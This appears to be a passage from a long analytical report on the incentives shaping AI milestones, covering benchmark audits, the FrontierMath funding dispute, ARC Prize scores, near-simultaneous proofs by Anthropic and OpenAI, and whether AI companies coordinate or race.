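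Companies also withhold some of their most impressive results. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. Each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first, and they named no algorithms and gave no methods. A company that cared only about fame would have published the attack so that cryptographers could confirm it.

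But secrecy can also be advertising, because calling a result too dangerous to show can make it sound powerful. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a forerunner of GPT-3, for fear of misuse. The decision probably brought the model far more attention than an ordinary release would have. OpenAI released the full version that November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. Keeping a result truly secret would also not have required a joint statement.

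Yet Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US government had briefed, confirmed that the cryptography discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use, as The Record (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*. No outside body had confirmed in 2019 that GPT-2 was dangerous. Both companies also brought forward their own move to newer encryption standards, to the first half of 2027, which is expensive and would be pointless if they didn't believe their results.

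The companies also had some reason to speak publicly, because other organisations need to change their encryption and won't do it without being told why. Their statement was more restrained than is usual in the industry. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, and each gave its main competitor half the credit.

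## What researchers, institutes and critics gain

Most people who produce or judge AI results outside the companies have no AI product to sell, but they can still gain from a striking result. Academics want credit from other researchers because it leads to jobs and grants. Institutes that test models need money, readers and access to the models, and authors need an audience. These motives affect which results become milestones and which criticisms become famous.

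### A dataset, a score and a ranking

Researchers can't credit the best program until they agree on how to compare programs. Early speech recognition researchers had no such agreement, and the engineer John Pierce accused the field of falling for glamorous theories that didn't perform. From the mid-1980s, Fred Jelinek of IBM and Charles Wayne of DARPA, the US military's research agency, promoted a remedy that became known as the common task method. Organisers publish a set of examples with the right answers, competitors train their programs on it, and a referee scores and ranks the programs. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) recounts that researchers who had updated their results about twice a year could now test an idea every hour.

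Suppose 100 groups each try one change to their program every month, and one change in 50 removes 3% of the remaining errors. A group working alone finds a useful change about once every four years. If all the groups share what works and the improvements add up, they find two a month and remove more than half of the errors in a year, even if nobody has a great idea.

AlexNet won the ImageNet picture-recognition contest in 2012. The winner's error rate fell from 28% in 2010 to 2.3% in 2017, the contest's last year, as each year's entrants built on the previous year's networks.

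DARPA's driving contests each had a common course, timed runs and a prize, but no shared dataset. In March 2004 the agency offered $1 million for the fastest driverless vehicle over about 230 kilometres of the Mojave Desert. The best vehicle travelled 12 kilometres. In October 2005 five vehicles finished a similar course, and Stanford's won $2 million. Two years later six vehicles completed a course through mock city streets.

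Competitors drop whatever doesn't raise the score, so the steady gains are in what the organisers measure. The desert course had no pedestrians or oncoming traffic. Google hired leading members of the winning teams and started its own project in 2009, but its sister company Waymo didn't open a driverless taxi service to the general public until 2020. In ImageNet, 45% of the pictures came from the United States and about 1% from China, so a program could lead the ranking and still do badly on Chinese street scenes.

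In *Data Science at the Singularity*, the statistician Donoho (2023) argues that the real cause of rapid progress in AI is the combination of shared data, shared code that anyone can rerun at once, and public challenges. He argues that people who talk of an "AI Singularity" mistake the effect of these practices for a mysterious new power. He thinks the same practices would have produced striking gains with some other technique if deep learning had never caught on.

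Donoho also gains from this explanation, since it moves the credit from AI to data science, his own field. Events since 2023 count against part of it. Progress has sped up even though the leading companies now keep their code and training data secret, so open code can't be essential. Those companies still use shared tests, so public challenges may matter as much as he says.

### Tests of everything

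Raji and colleagues take their title from a *Sesame Street* book in which Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the whole wide world. Its rooms include a hall for very light things and another for carrots. They consider benchmarks that supposedly measure "visual understanding" or "language understanding" equally arbitrary. The common task method suited narrow jobs such as transcribing speech, where everyone could see whether the test resembled the job. Nobody can check this for a test of general ability, because there is no list of what general ability includes.

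One of their main examples is GLUE, a 2018 benchmark for general language understanding. Its creators asked colleagues for ideas, received about 30 proposals, and dropped those with licensing problems, awkward formats or too little room for improvement. The remaining tasks all involved classifying a sentence or a pair of sentences. In January 2021 Microsoft announced that its model had beaten the human score on GLUE's successor, and called this "an important milestone toward general AI".

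This objection applies to the idea of a path. If researchers decide in advance that passing a certain test counts as a step towards general intelligence, the next program to pass will look like a step, regardless of what else it can do.

In Zhu's data, a general factor, which is a single number per model, accounts for 79.4% of the variation in scores on twelve benchmarks. This weakens one part of the argument, because scores on even arbitrarily chosen tests help predict scores on others. But Raji and colleagues are right that a high score doesn't show how close a model is to general ability, since the factor can't measure abilities that all the tests leave out.

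### Two audits of benchmarks

Academic credit has done little to make benchmarks rigorous. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the articles gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Some used exams written for people, which can mislead. For example, a school contest that forbids calculators uses numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so a good score doesn't predict how a model will handle large numbers.

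Only 16.0% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Suppose one model scores 90% and another 88% on 1,000 questions. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.7 to 4.7 points, so the second model may be just as good. A researcher who leaves out this calculation can announce a new record without admitting that the difference may be due to chance.

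The other 46.6% of benchmarks may still be valid, since their creators published no evidence either way. The reviewers also had to make judgement calls, and when two of them coded the same article, their agreement was only moderate.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 widely used benchmarks and found that 29 were highly saturated. Their index is

S = exp(−R²),

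where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best models, divided by the statistical uncertainty of that gap. If the gap is small compared with the uncertainty, S is close to 1, and they count anything from 0.7 upwards as high.

The "nearly half" figure depends heavily on how they calculated the uncertainty. To stop a few huge tests from dominating, they treated each benchmark as if it had only the square root of its number of questions. If the best model scores 90% and the fifth 88% on 1,000 questions, this method gives S = 0.94, which they call very high saturation. With the full number of questions, S is 0.13, which is low. The ranking of benchmarks from most to least saturated hardly changes between the two methods, but only 18.3% of the benchmarks stay in the same one of their five saturation bands.

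The index also measures only whether the top models' scores are close together, so it can be high when all of them do badly. Saturation can be a good sign, as Akhtar and colleagues point out, because models may have mastered the task. They found that hiding the test questions made no clear difference, but only four of their 60 benchmarks hid them, which is too few to tell.

When models score near the top of a test, researchers have a reason to publish a harder one. Its creators get credit when models fail it, and a company gains a milestone when its model passes. This cycle produces some of the regular firsts in AI, though models still have to improve to pass each new test.

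### Who paid for FrontierMath

Institutes that build such tests often need money from the companies whose models they test. In November 2024 Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems that typically take a specialist several hours. More than 60 mathematicians contributed. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with around 2% for earlier models. Epoch AI first publicly thanked OpenAI for its support after that announcement.

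A forum post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, objected that many of the contributing mathematicians had not known about the funding. Epoch AI then explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI also had the solutions, except those for a set of 50 problems that Epoch AI was still finalising. Epoch AI had needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. It could have told contributors that an AI company was paying, but admitted that it had not done so consistently. One of its staff said that OpenAI had made only a verbal agreement not to train on the problems.

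OpenAI could have benefited from the problems without training on them, by testing many versions of a model and keeping the one that scored best. Epoch AI's lead mathematician believed the 25% score but said the institute had not yet verified it. The following April, Epoch AI tested the released version of o3 and got about 10%. The gap doesn't show that OpenAI cheated, because the released version used less computing power and Epoch AI used a larger set of problems. On a test of graduate-level science, Epoch AI found that most developers' reported scores were close to its own.

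The economist Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, wrote of "the collapse of Frontier Math", but Epoch AI kept the benchmark going. The institute had known of errors in 2% of the problems and allowed for 10% to be cautious. But in June 2026, after an AI-assisted review, it corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the total, according to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose and the ranking of models stayed broadly similar. The errors had made AI look worse than it was, which is not what one would expect if OpenAI's money had bought a flattering test.

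Epoch AI now lists its income in *Funders*. Its main supporter is Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation that also funds much AI safety research. Coefficient Giving's listed grants to Epoch AI since 2022 total about $47.8 million, including $22.7 million in October 2026. One forum user estimated that FrontierMath had cost between $400,000 and $2 million, so OpenAI's fee was probably a small part of the institute's income. Epoch AI has also worked for Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, and it invests some of its money in AI and chip shares.

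The shares give Epoch AI a financial stake in an AI boom, but its need for attention probably influences it more. If AI stopped improving, far fewer people would read the work of an institute that tracks its progress. That is a reason to compare Epoch AI's figures with other people's, but not to dismiss them.

### The ARC Prize

François Chollet, an AI researcher, devised ARC-AGI, a series of visual puzzles that are easy for people and hard for programs. The nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation runs contests on them. On its fundraising page, *Contribute to Open AI Progress*, the foundation tells donors that AI systems "still lack extremely basic capabilities that humans possess" and offers them the chance to "directly influence the direction of frontier AI research". Some donors may also help set the criteria for the next benchmark. Google gave $100,000, and five AI laboratories helped pay for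 the third version, ARC-AGI-3.

The foundation gains whether models fail or succeed, because failure shows that its puzzles are needed and success is news. After it tested o3 in 2024, its donation page said, "nearly everyone in tech has heard of it". Chollet and his co-founder Mike Knoop also run Ndea, an AI company taking a different approach from the large laboratories, so they have another reason to stress what language models can't do.

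ARC Prize says that donations don't affect its scoring, and it appointed outside academics to check its procedures, including Melanie Mitchell, who wrote about the first-step fallacy. A dispute in 2026 suggests that it resists pressure. When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March, every leading model scored below 1%. In July, OpenAI complained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* that the official set-up didn't let its model retain its reasoning between steps. In September, ARC Prize reported 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra with its standard set-up. According to EconoTimes (2026), ARC Prize also recorded 99.9% with a set-up adapted to the provider, and OpenAI publicised the higher figure. Both scores are accurate, but someone who read only OpenAI's announcement would have thought the puzzles were solved.

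The foundation offered $2 million in prizes for the 2026 contest and expected leading entrants to publish their methods. The best score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25%, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026*. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one system that scored 87.22% on the public ranking. Its builders took a freely available language model, compressed it to fit the contest's hardware, and had several agents write and test programs for each puzzle. They found no single component explained the result.

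The common task method tends to produce this kind of progress. This progress also counts against the idea that the puzzles needed something language models lacked, because its main ingredients were the same ones behind other recent milestones: a language model, agents that write code and, in some versions, reinforcement learning.

### Safety groups, forecasters and sceptics

Groups that warn about AI raise money more easily when the danger looks close. METR's chart of time horizons has probably done more than any other chart to make it look close. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR had just 14 tasks in the range of one to four hours, where the horizons of the best models of 2025 fell. METR had also published descriptions of its tasks, many of them computer-security contests, so a company could, even unintentionally, raise its models' horizons by training on similar tasks.

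People who replied to the post defended the trend but not the individual points. A METR employee showed that horizons still grew exponentially when a different curve replaced METR's formula. Another reader assumed no particular curve and found much the same trend, with wider margins of error. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR had printed such intervals on the chart, but people still drew dramatic conclusions from the latest point.

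METR has also published results that make AI look less impressive, such as its 2025 trial in which AI slowed programmers down. A group interested only in alarm would not have published that. But METR depends on companies for access, which is why it had to let Anthropic redact its report on the pace of research.

Forecasters have a similar incentive to tell a vivid story. *AI 2027* set its most dramatic events in 2027, which its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, considered the single most likely year. His median was 2028, meaning he thought the events were about as likely to come before that year as after it. A scenario needs one date, and the earlier one makes a better story. But naming a date also makes it easy to see when a forecaster is wrong.

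Sceptics sell books too. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna published *The AI Con* in 2025, a year after Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI Snake Oil*. On the opposite side, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. All three titles suggest little doubt. An author who has built a reputation on one answer also has more to lose than most people by changing it. Narayanan and Kapoor have shown some willingness to accept that loss. They renamed their newsletter, also called *AI Snake Oil*, after their more moderate essay *AI as Normal Technology*.

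A bet can test whether someone believes what they write. Gary Marcus has agreed with Miles Brundage to give $2,000 to charity if AI can do at least eight of their ten tasks by the end of 2027. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000. These odds favour Marcus unless the chance of eight successes is above 91%. Marcus has therefore committed himself to much less in the bet than in his articles, while Brundage has taken a real risk for his optimism.

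### Credit for finding mistakes

The same wish for credit leads people to expose false results. Thomas Bloom corrected OpenAI's claim about the Erdős problems within a day, and a forum user made Epoch AI explain its contract. Both gained some standing by doing so. In 2015 ImageNet's organisers found that a team from the Chinese company Baidu had used about 30 accounts to test its program some 200 times in six months, although the rules allowed only two a week. They barred Baidu for a year. They could catch this because every competitor had to submit its entries to them for scoring.

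Shared tests also let researchers check whether a field's reported progress is real. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new pictures by following ImageNet's original procedure as closely as they could, then tested well-known networks on them. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, so the published scores overstated how well the networks would do on new pictures. But the networks stayed in nearly the same order, and gains on the old pictures went with slightly larger gains on the new ones. Years of competition for the top place had produced real progress, and researchers could build on one another's work because the scores were comparable.

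Mistakes in a little-used benchmark may never be noticed, but better rules can help. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, published in September 2026, introduced a benchmark of 68 Erdős problems that were still open in August. Bloom chose the problems, and each is formally stated in Lean. A model has to prove or disprove them within a fixed budget. Nobody had the answers, so no company could have trained on them, and a score of three out of 68 shows the failures along with the successes.

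## Whether anyone coordinates the milestones

Public lists, such as Thomas Bloom's collection of Erdős problems, give every laboratory the same targets, so results can arrive in clusters that look planned. A cluster might come from deliberate coordination, but it could also come from rivals who want the same prize, or from people who use the same tools and have had no contact.

### What each explanation would leave behind

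People who plan something together usually leave messages about it. In the 2000s, executives at Apple, Google, Intel and several other companies agreed not to recruit one another's engineers. Outsiders could see only that the companies weren't poaching staff, which didn't prove they had an agreement. Emails, including some between Steve Jobs of Apple and Eric Schmidt of Google, exposed it. The US Justice Department sued six companies in 2010, and four later paid $415 million to settle a lawsuit by their employees.

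American law also requires more than similar behaviour. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court ruled that customers who bring an antitrust case because competitors act alike need facts that suggest an agreement. Courts often look for a company doing something that would hurt it unless its competitors did the same. An AI company would fit that description if it finished a famous proof and then waited for a competitor to catch up so that they could share the credit.

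Competitors rush, react to rumours and quarrel over who came first. Mills reported all three in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations.

The clearest case of researchers converging through shared tools comes from quantum cryptography. Nobody can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state, so a message encoded in one might be impossible to copy even in encrypted form. UCSB's *An Open Quantum Encryption Problem, Solved Twice in One Day* reports that Prabhanjan Ananth and Amit Sahai posted a proof about such encryption on the morning of 23 July. Seyoon Ragavan, a graduate student at MIT, posted a proof of the same result three hours and eighteen minutes later. All three had started from the same talk, and in their papers they credited the same AI model with the central idea. Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem* identifies the model as GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra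 and notes that the researchers used it in different ways.

Both teams got the same question from the talk at the same time, and then the same idea from the model, without needing to know about each other.

| Explanation | Evidence it would leave | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A joint plan | Messages, agreed dates, restraint that costs a company money | The recruitment agreements of the 2000s |
| Rivals with the same goal | Reactions to rumours, hurried publication, quarrels over credit | Navier–Stokes, September 2026 |
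| Shared tools | The same idea without any contact | Quantum encryption, July 2026 |

### Two proofs in one afternoon

In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both proved a conjecture that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant had made in 1979. It concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. If the rows of the table are *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a larger table, each is a sum of products, with one product for every way of choosing entries so that each row and each column has exactly one. In the determinant, half of the products have a minus sign.

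A table with 20 rows has about 2.4 billion billion of these products. The minus signs allow a shortcut, so a computer can find the determinant in a few thousand steps. The fastest known method for the permanent needs about 2^n steps for a table with n rows, or roughly a million for 20 rows. Valiant conjectured that no method for the permanent built from additions and multiplications could keep the number of steps below a fixed power of n.

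In technical terms, he conjectured that two classes of calculation, VP and VNP, are different. This is an algebraic version of P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that many experts expected to need the algebraic result before they could settle P versus NP.

Bauschard (2026), in *We Are Already Entering the Singularity*, puts the two announcements five hours apart. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 compared when the papers entered the companies' public code repositories and, in *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), reports a gap of 3 hours 47 minutes, with Anthropic first.

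| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Named author | Claude | OpenAI, using an unnamed internal model |
| Paper | 70 pages | 30 pages |
| Lean proof | 73,000 lines | 440,000 lines |
| Minimum number of steps | exp(c · (log n)^(4/3)) | exp(c · (log n)^(5/4)) |
| Also covers | | Methods that only approximate the permanent (not in the Lean proof) |

Anthropic's minimum is n raised to the power c · (log n)^(1/3), and OpenAI's is n raised to the power c · (log n)^(1/4), where c is a positive constant that may differ between the two companies. Both exponents grow without limit as the table gets larger, so both minimums eventually exceed any fixed power of n, with Anthropic's growing faster.

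The different results suggest that the companies had not simply shared a proof. But the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) writes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the methods have a lot in common. His first impression is that both proofs compress the calculation and finish with diagonalisation, an old technique that constructs something different from every item on a list. 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, also reports that the proofs have some similar ideas but differ at key steps.

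Neither company used geometric complexity theory, a research programme that Ketan Mulmuley and Milind Sohoni began in 2001 for this kind of problem. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Lance Fortnow explains that Anthropic's proof relies on a variant of a theory by the mathematician Volker Strassen, which splits the problem into two cases. It is not much of a coincidence that both companies avoided the programme, because other mathematicians had already shown that its original strategy could not work.

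The timing needs more explanation, because two teams finishing at random moments within the same ten weeks would finish less than four hours apart only about once in 200 cases. The teams could have planned it together, or one company could have had a proof ready and published it as soon as its competitor did.

OpenAI's account supports the second explanation. In its notes on the proof, the company wrote that it had obtained the result on 6 November, but it gave no evidence for that date. It also wrote that it would leave mathematicians to decide who was first, a question that partners in a joint plan would probably have settled beforehand. The 440,000 lines of Lean also suggest that OpenAI had done most of the work before Anthropic published. The gap of 3 hours 47 minutes therefore shows how quickly OpenAI could respond, but is weak evidence of how close together the discoveries were.

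The companies had done something similar a month earlier, in the opposite order. The exponential-time hypothesis is roughly the claim that any method for solving certain logic puzzles takes a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of unknowns. In late October OpenAI published a faster method, which refuted the hypothesis, and Anthropic released its own paper soon afterwards. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) adds that two other researchers, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali, had posted simpler proofs by 28 October.

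People who publish second have an advantage even if they never read the first proof. Before October, most specialists believed the hypothesis, so few had reason to spend months looking for a faster method. After OpenAI's announcement, everyone knew one existed. Writing about the September result in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison suggests that knowing a solution exists may be enough to set off rival AI efforts.

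Bauschard includes the two VP versus VNP proofs among the events of six days in November that he thinks look like the start of the singularity. But two proofs of one conjecture add only one theorem, and if OpenAI published because Anthropic had, they are not independent signs of a faster pace. They also show that more than one company's models can produce such a proof, which supports the idea that the milestones share a cause.

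### Merton's multiples

Simultaneous discovery is much older than AI. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961) that it is the normal pattern in science, and that discoveries made only once need explaining. He and Elinor Barber studied 264 cases of multiple discovery, of which 179 involved two discoverers and 51 involved three. The discoveries came within a year of each other in about a fifth of the cases, and ten or more years apart in about a third.

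Merton argued that once the necessary knowledge exists and enough people care about a problem, somebody will solve it, and often several people will. Many discoveries that appear to have one discoverer would have had several if the other researchers hadn't stopped when they saw the first result in print.

The cases from 2026 partly fit this account. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result 12 hours after Tristan Buckmaster announced related results with Levent Alpöge, and that both teams relied heavily on Diego Córdoba's work. Anthropic's paper on VP and VNP cites more than a hundred earlier works, including an OpenAI manuscript.

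But Merton's account doesn't explain why these solutions came in 2026. The best general lower bounds for algebraic circuits dated from 1973 and 1983, so the published ideas had been available to mathematicians for decades. The models had changed much more than the mathematics had. If a new tool made the problem solvable, we would expect the companies with the best versions of it to solve the problem at around the same time.

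The historian of science Derek de Solla Price pointed out that many multiples, discoveries made independently by more than one person, could arise by chance. He imagined 1,000 blindfolded people, each reaching without coordination for one of 1,000 equally ripe apples. Nobody would reach for about 368 of the apples, one person would reach for each of another 368, two people for each of 184, and three or more for each of the other 80.

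AI companies don't choose problems at random, however, and fame makes overlap more likely. If two companies each solve a random ten of 100 problems, they will on average solve one in common. If each instead solves a random ten of the 20 most famous, they will on average solve five in common. The economist Thomas Schelling used the term "focal point" for an obvious choice that people can settle on without talking to one another, and the Clay Institute's prize list is one for AI companies.

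Researchers can also make discoveries separately and then coordinate the announcement. In 1858 Charles Darwin's friends arranged for the Linnean Society in London to hear his work on natural selection together with Alfred Russel Wallace's. Anthropic and OpenAI did something similar with their joint statement on cryptography in December 2026. The companies coordinated the disclosure, but that doesn't suggest they had planned the discoveries.

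### How Moore's law became a schedule

Expectations can coordinate an industry without any agreement among its members. In the 1990s Harro van Lente and Arie Rip, two Dutch researchers who studied technology and society, described how a promise turns into a requirement. Someone says that a technology will reach a certain level, and if enough people believe it, they build that level into their research plans and budgets. A company that doesn't try to reach it then has to explain why, and may fall behind those that do. The money and effort make the promise more likely to come true, which makes the next promise more believable.

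Moore's law is an example of how a forecast can coordinate companies. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on the most economical chip had doubled about every year, and he predicted that this would continue for ten more years. In 1975 he changed the forecast to a doubling every two years. No chipmaker had to follow it, but one that expected its competitors to keep up had good reason to do the same.

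In the early 1990s the American semiconductor industry began publishing this expectation as a schedule, and at the end of the decade Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan joined the effort. Committees of engineers worked out what each part of the manufacturing process would have to achieve up to 15 years ahead. They marked in red the requirements nobody yet knew how to meet, so researchers could see where work was needed.

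A schedule helped because a chip factory depends on many suppliers. A new printing machine is useless if the chemicals it needs arrive two years later. Companies therefore followed the roadmap out of self-interest, and some tried to beat it. The 1994 edition expected chips with details 180 nanometres wide in 2001, and the 1997 edition brought the date forward to 1999.

Roadmaps could not guarantee that every target would be met on time. The 2001 edition forecast that the fastest parts of a chip would run at about 11.5 gigahertz by 2010, but ordinary processors that year ran at three or four, because faster chips got too hot. The last edition of the international roadmap came out in 2016.

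For more than 25 years, companies in the industry kept pace with a forecast that each could read for itself. They then coordinated openly on technical requirements while still competing on designs and prices.

### Whether AI has a roadmap

AI has no industry-wide schedule of this kind, but expectations still influence companies' plans. Scaling laws help a company justify buying chips for a larger model. Nvidia announces its chip generations years ahead. In March 2025 it gave dates for new generations in 2026, 2027 and 2028, so data-centre builders, power companies and AI laboratories could plan around the same dates without consulting one another.

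Companies also set themselves public deadlines. In October 2025 Altman said OpenAI aimed to have an automated research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI later announced that it had reached the first goal. In van Lente and Rip's terms, the promise had become a requirement, and meeting it counted as a milestone.

*AI 2027* was meant to make readers worry about how soon AI might escape human control. But even a warning can speed up development, because a company that believes its competitors could automate AI research by 2027 has a reason to hurry.

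The effect of these expectations is hard to measure, because an accurate forecast might have caused the progress or only predicted it. Faster progress on widely watched benchmarks than on obscure ones would suggest that expectations matter. Progress on the lesser-known WeirdML did not speed up, which is consistent with that pattern, but it is only one benchmark. OpenAI's pretraining went off course in the years before 2026 despite these expectations.

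Governments set targets more openly. China's 2017 plan for AI aimed for major breakthroughs by 2025 and world leadership by 2030. In November 2025 the US government launched the Genesis Mission, which directs the Department of Energy to choose at least 20 scientific challenges for AI. The next month 24 organisations, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed agreements to take part. This coordination may produce milestones of its own, but not every AI effort began with a government target. DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort began with a rumour.

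Governments have also misjudged which technique would work. In 1982 Japan began its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year attempt to build computers specialised for logical reasoning. The United States and Britain started large programmes partly in response. Very little of the technology in today's language models comes from the Japanese machines.

### A common ideology

Some critics think AI companies follow a shared belief system. In *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that the pursuit of artificial general intelligence comes from seven overlapping movements, whose initials form the acronym TESCREAL. They include transhumanism (improving human beings through technology), effective altruism (trying to work out how to do the most good) and longtermism (giving great weight to the distant future). Gebru and Torres trace these movements to twentieth-century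 eugenics and argue that the movements' followers have used the promise of a technological utopia to justify building systems too general for anyone to test properly.

There is good evidence that founders and funders of the leading AI companies share a social network. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long funded work on the dangers of AI, invested early in DeepMind and led Anthropic's first large funding round. Several founders of the leading companies took part in the same debates about superintelligence long before their companies had products.

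But people in these movements disagree about what to do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did much to found one of them, wants to stop the development of superintelligence, while Altman is trying to build it. Gebru and Torres reply that those who fear superintelligence and those who look forward to it both treat it as the most important subject, which draws attention and money to it. They are right that the two groups share this assumption, but it doesn't amount to a plan, since it leads some people to build the technology and others to demand a ban on it.

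The goal is also older than most of the seven movements. In 1955 the organisers of the Dartmouth workshop, which gave AI its name, proposed to investigate how a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence. DeepSeek, which did not come out of the Californian circles that Gebru and Torres describe, says it is pursuing general intelligence too, so people can evidently arrive at this aim in other ways.

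Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make a narrower criticism in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025). They argue that the term creates an illusion of consensus, because researchers who use it may want different things. They say it also lets developers put off hard decisions about what a system is for, by assuming that a general system will be useful for everything. They would prefer researchers to pursue many specific goals and to involve more of the people the technology affects.

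If "AGI" has no agreed meaning, engineers can't use the term to decide what to build next. It can still influence where money goes, since an investor doesn't need a definition to decide that one company is ahead in the race for AGI. A defender of AGI as a goal could answer that general models have improved at many tasks together, so aiming for generality has been productive. That answer is fair, but it doesn't show that the public would have chosen the same goal.

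Not everyone in the field shares the aim of building AGI. In a survey for a 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, about three-quarters of respondents, most of them academics, put building systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing AGI directly. Building AGI is mainly the shared aim of a few companies, which also have most of the computing power.

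### Trying to slow down together

In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a joint statement published on 28 July 2026, employees of several AI companies asked for a way to control the pace of AI development. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, counted 1,134 signatories that day from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and elsewhere. The statement now has 1,171 signatories, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic.

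They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, because each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added that he would like laboratories to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk supported him. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei proposed a law that would require outside testing, place evaluators inside laboratories and let the government block risky training. A company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser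 to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies would shape the rules to suit themselves.

Anthropic also announced that it was delaying pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks and that, as an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days.

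Even talking about a slowdown carries legal risk. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI on 18 September, alleging that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption for talks about safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

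Public statements can be evidence of an agreement if competitors use them to exchange assurances. But four executives may also support the same proposal because each would prefer to slow down if the others did too. The plaintiffs' case would be much stronger if they found private messages in which the companies promised one another specific delays.

AI companies find it hard to slow down together, which is some evidence that they haven't been coordinating all along. It isn't proof, because some agreements are much easier to keep than others. Suppose two companies each earn 3 if both wait and 2 if both race, while a company that races alone earns 4 and leaves the other with 1. Each company earns one more by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and earn 2, although both would rather have 3. An agreement to wait therefore needs some way to detect and punish cheating.

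Chipmakers had a reason to follow their roadmap, since a company that ignored the schedule risked finding that its suppliers weren't ready. AI companies could likewise share technical standards, or agree on when to announce a result, without being able to enforce a slowdown. Their failure to slow down together is therefore weak evidence against such small agreements. It is much stronger evidence against a hidden body directing the whole industry, because a body that could decide which milestones appear and when should also be able to delay one.

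In this example, the companies would race without any agreement, so a secret plan isn't needed to explain the race. It is still possible that they have secretly agreed to race and are only pretending to want a slowdown.

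## Evidence that publicity cannot easily shape

Companies choose which problems their models attempt, which results to publish, and when to publish them. But they can't make a false theorem true or change what forecasters wrote years ago. Computer-checked proofs and dated forecasts are therefore harder to slant than announcements, although selection can distort both kinds of evidence.

### Three successes out of how many

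Suppose a company announces that its model has solved three open problems. Its success rate was 75% if it tried four problems, but 1.5% if it tried 200. The announcement would be true either way, but someone with a similar problem should expect a solution only in the first case.

A model with a 1.5% chance of solving each of 200 problems has a 95% chance of solving at least one, so a company that can pay for enough attempts will nearly always have something to announce, even if it doesn't intend to mislead anyone.

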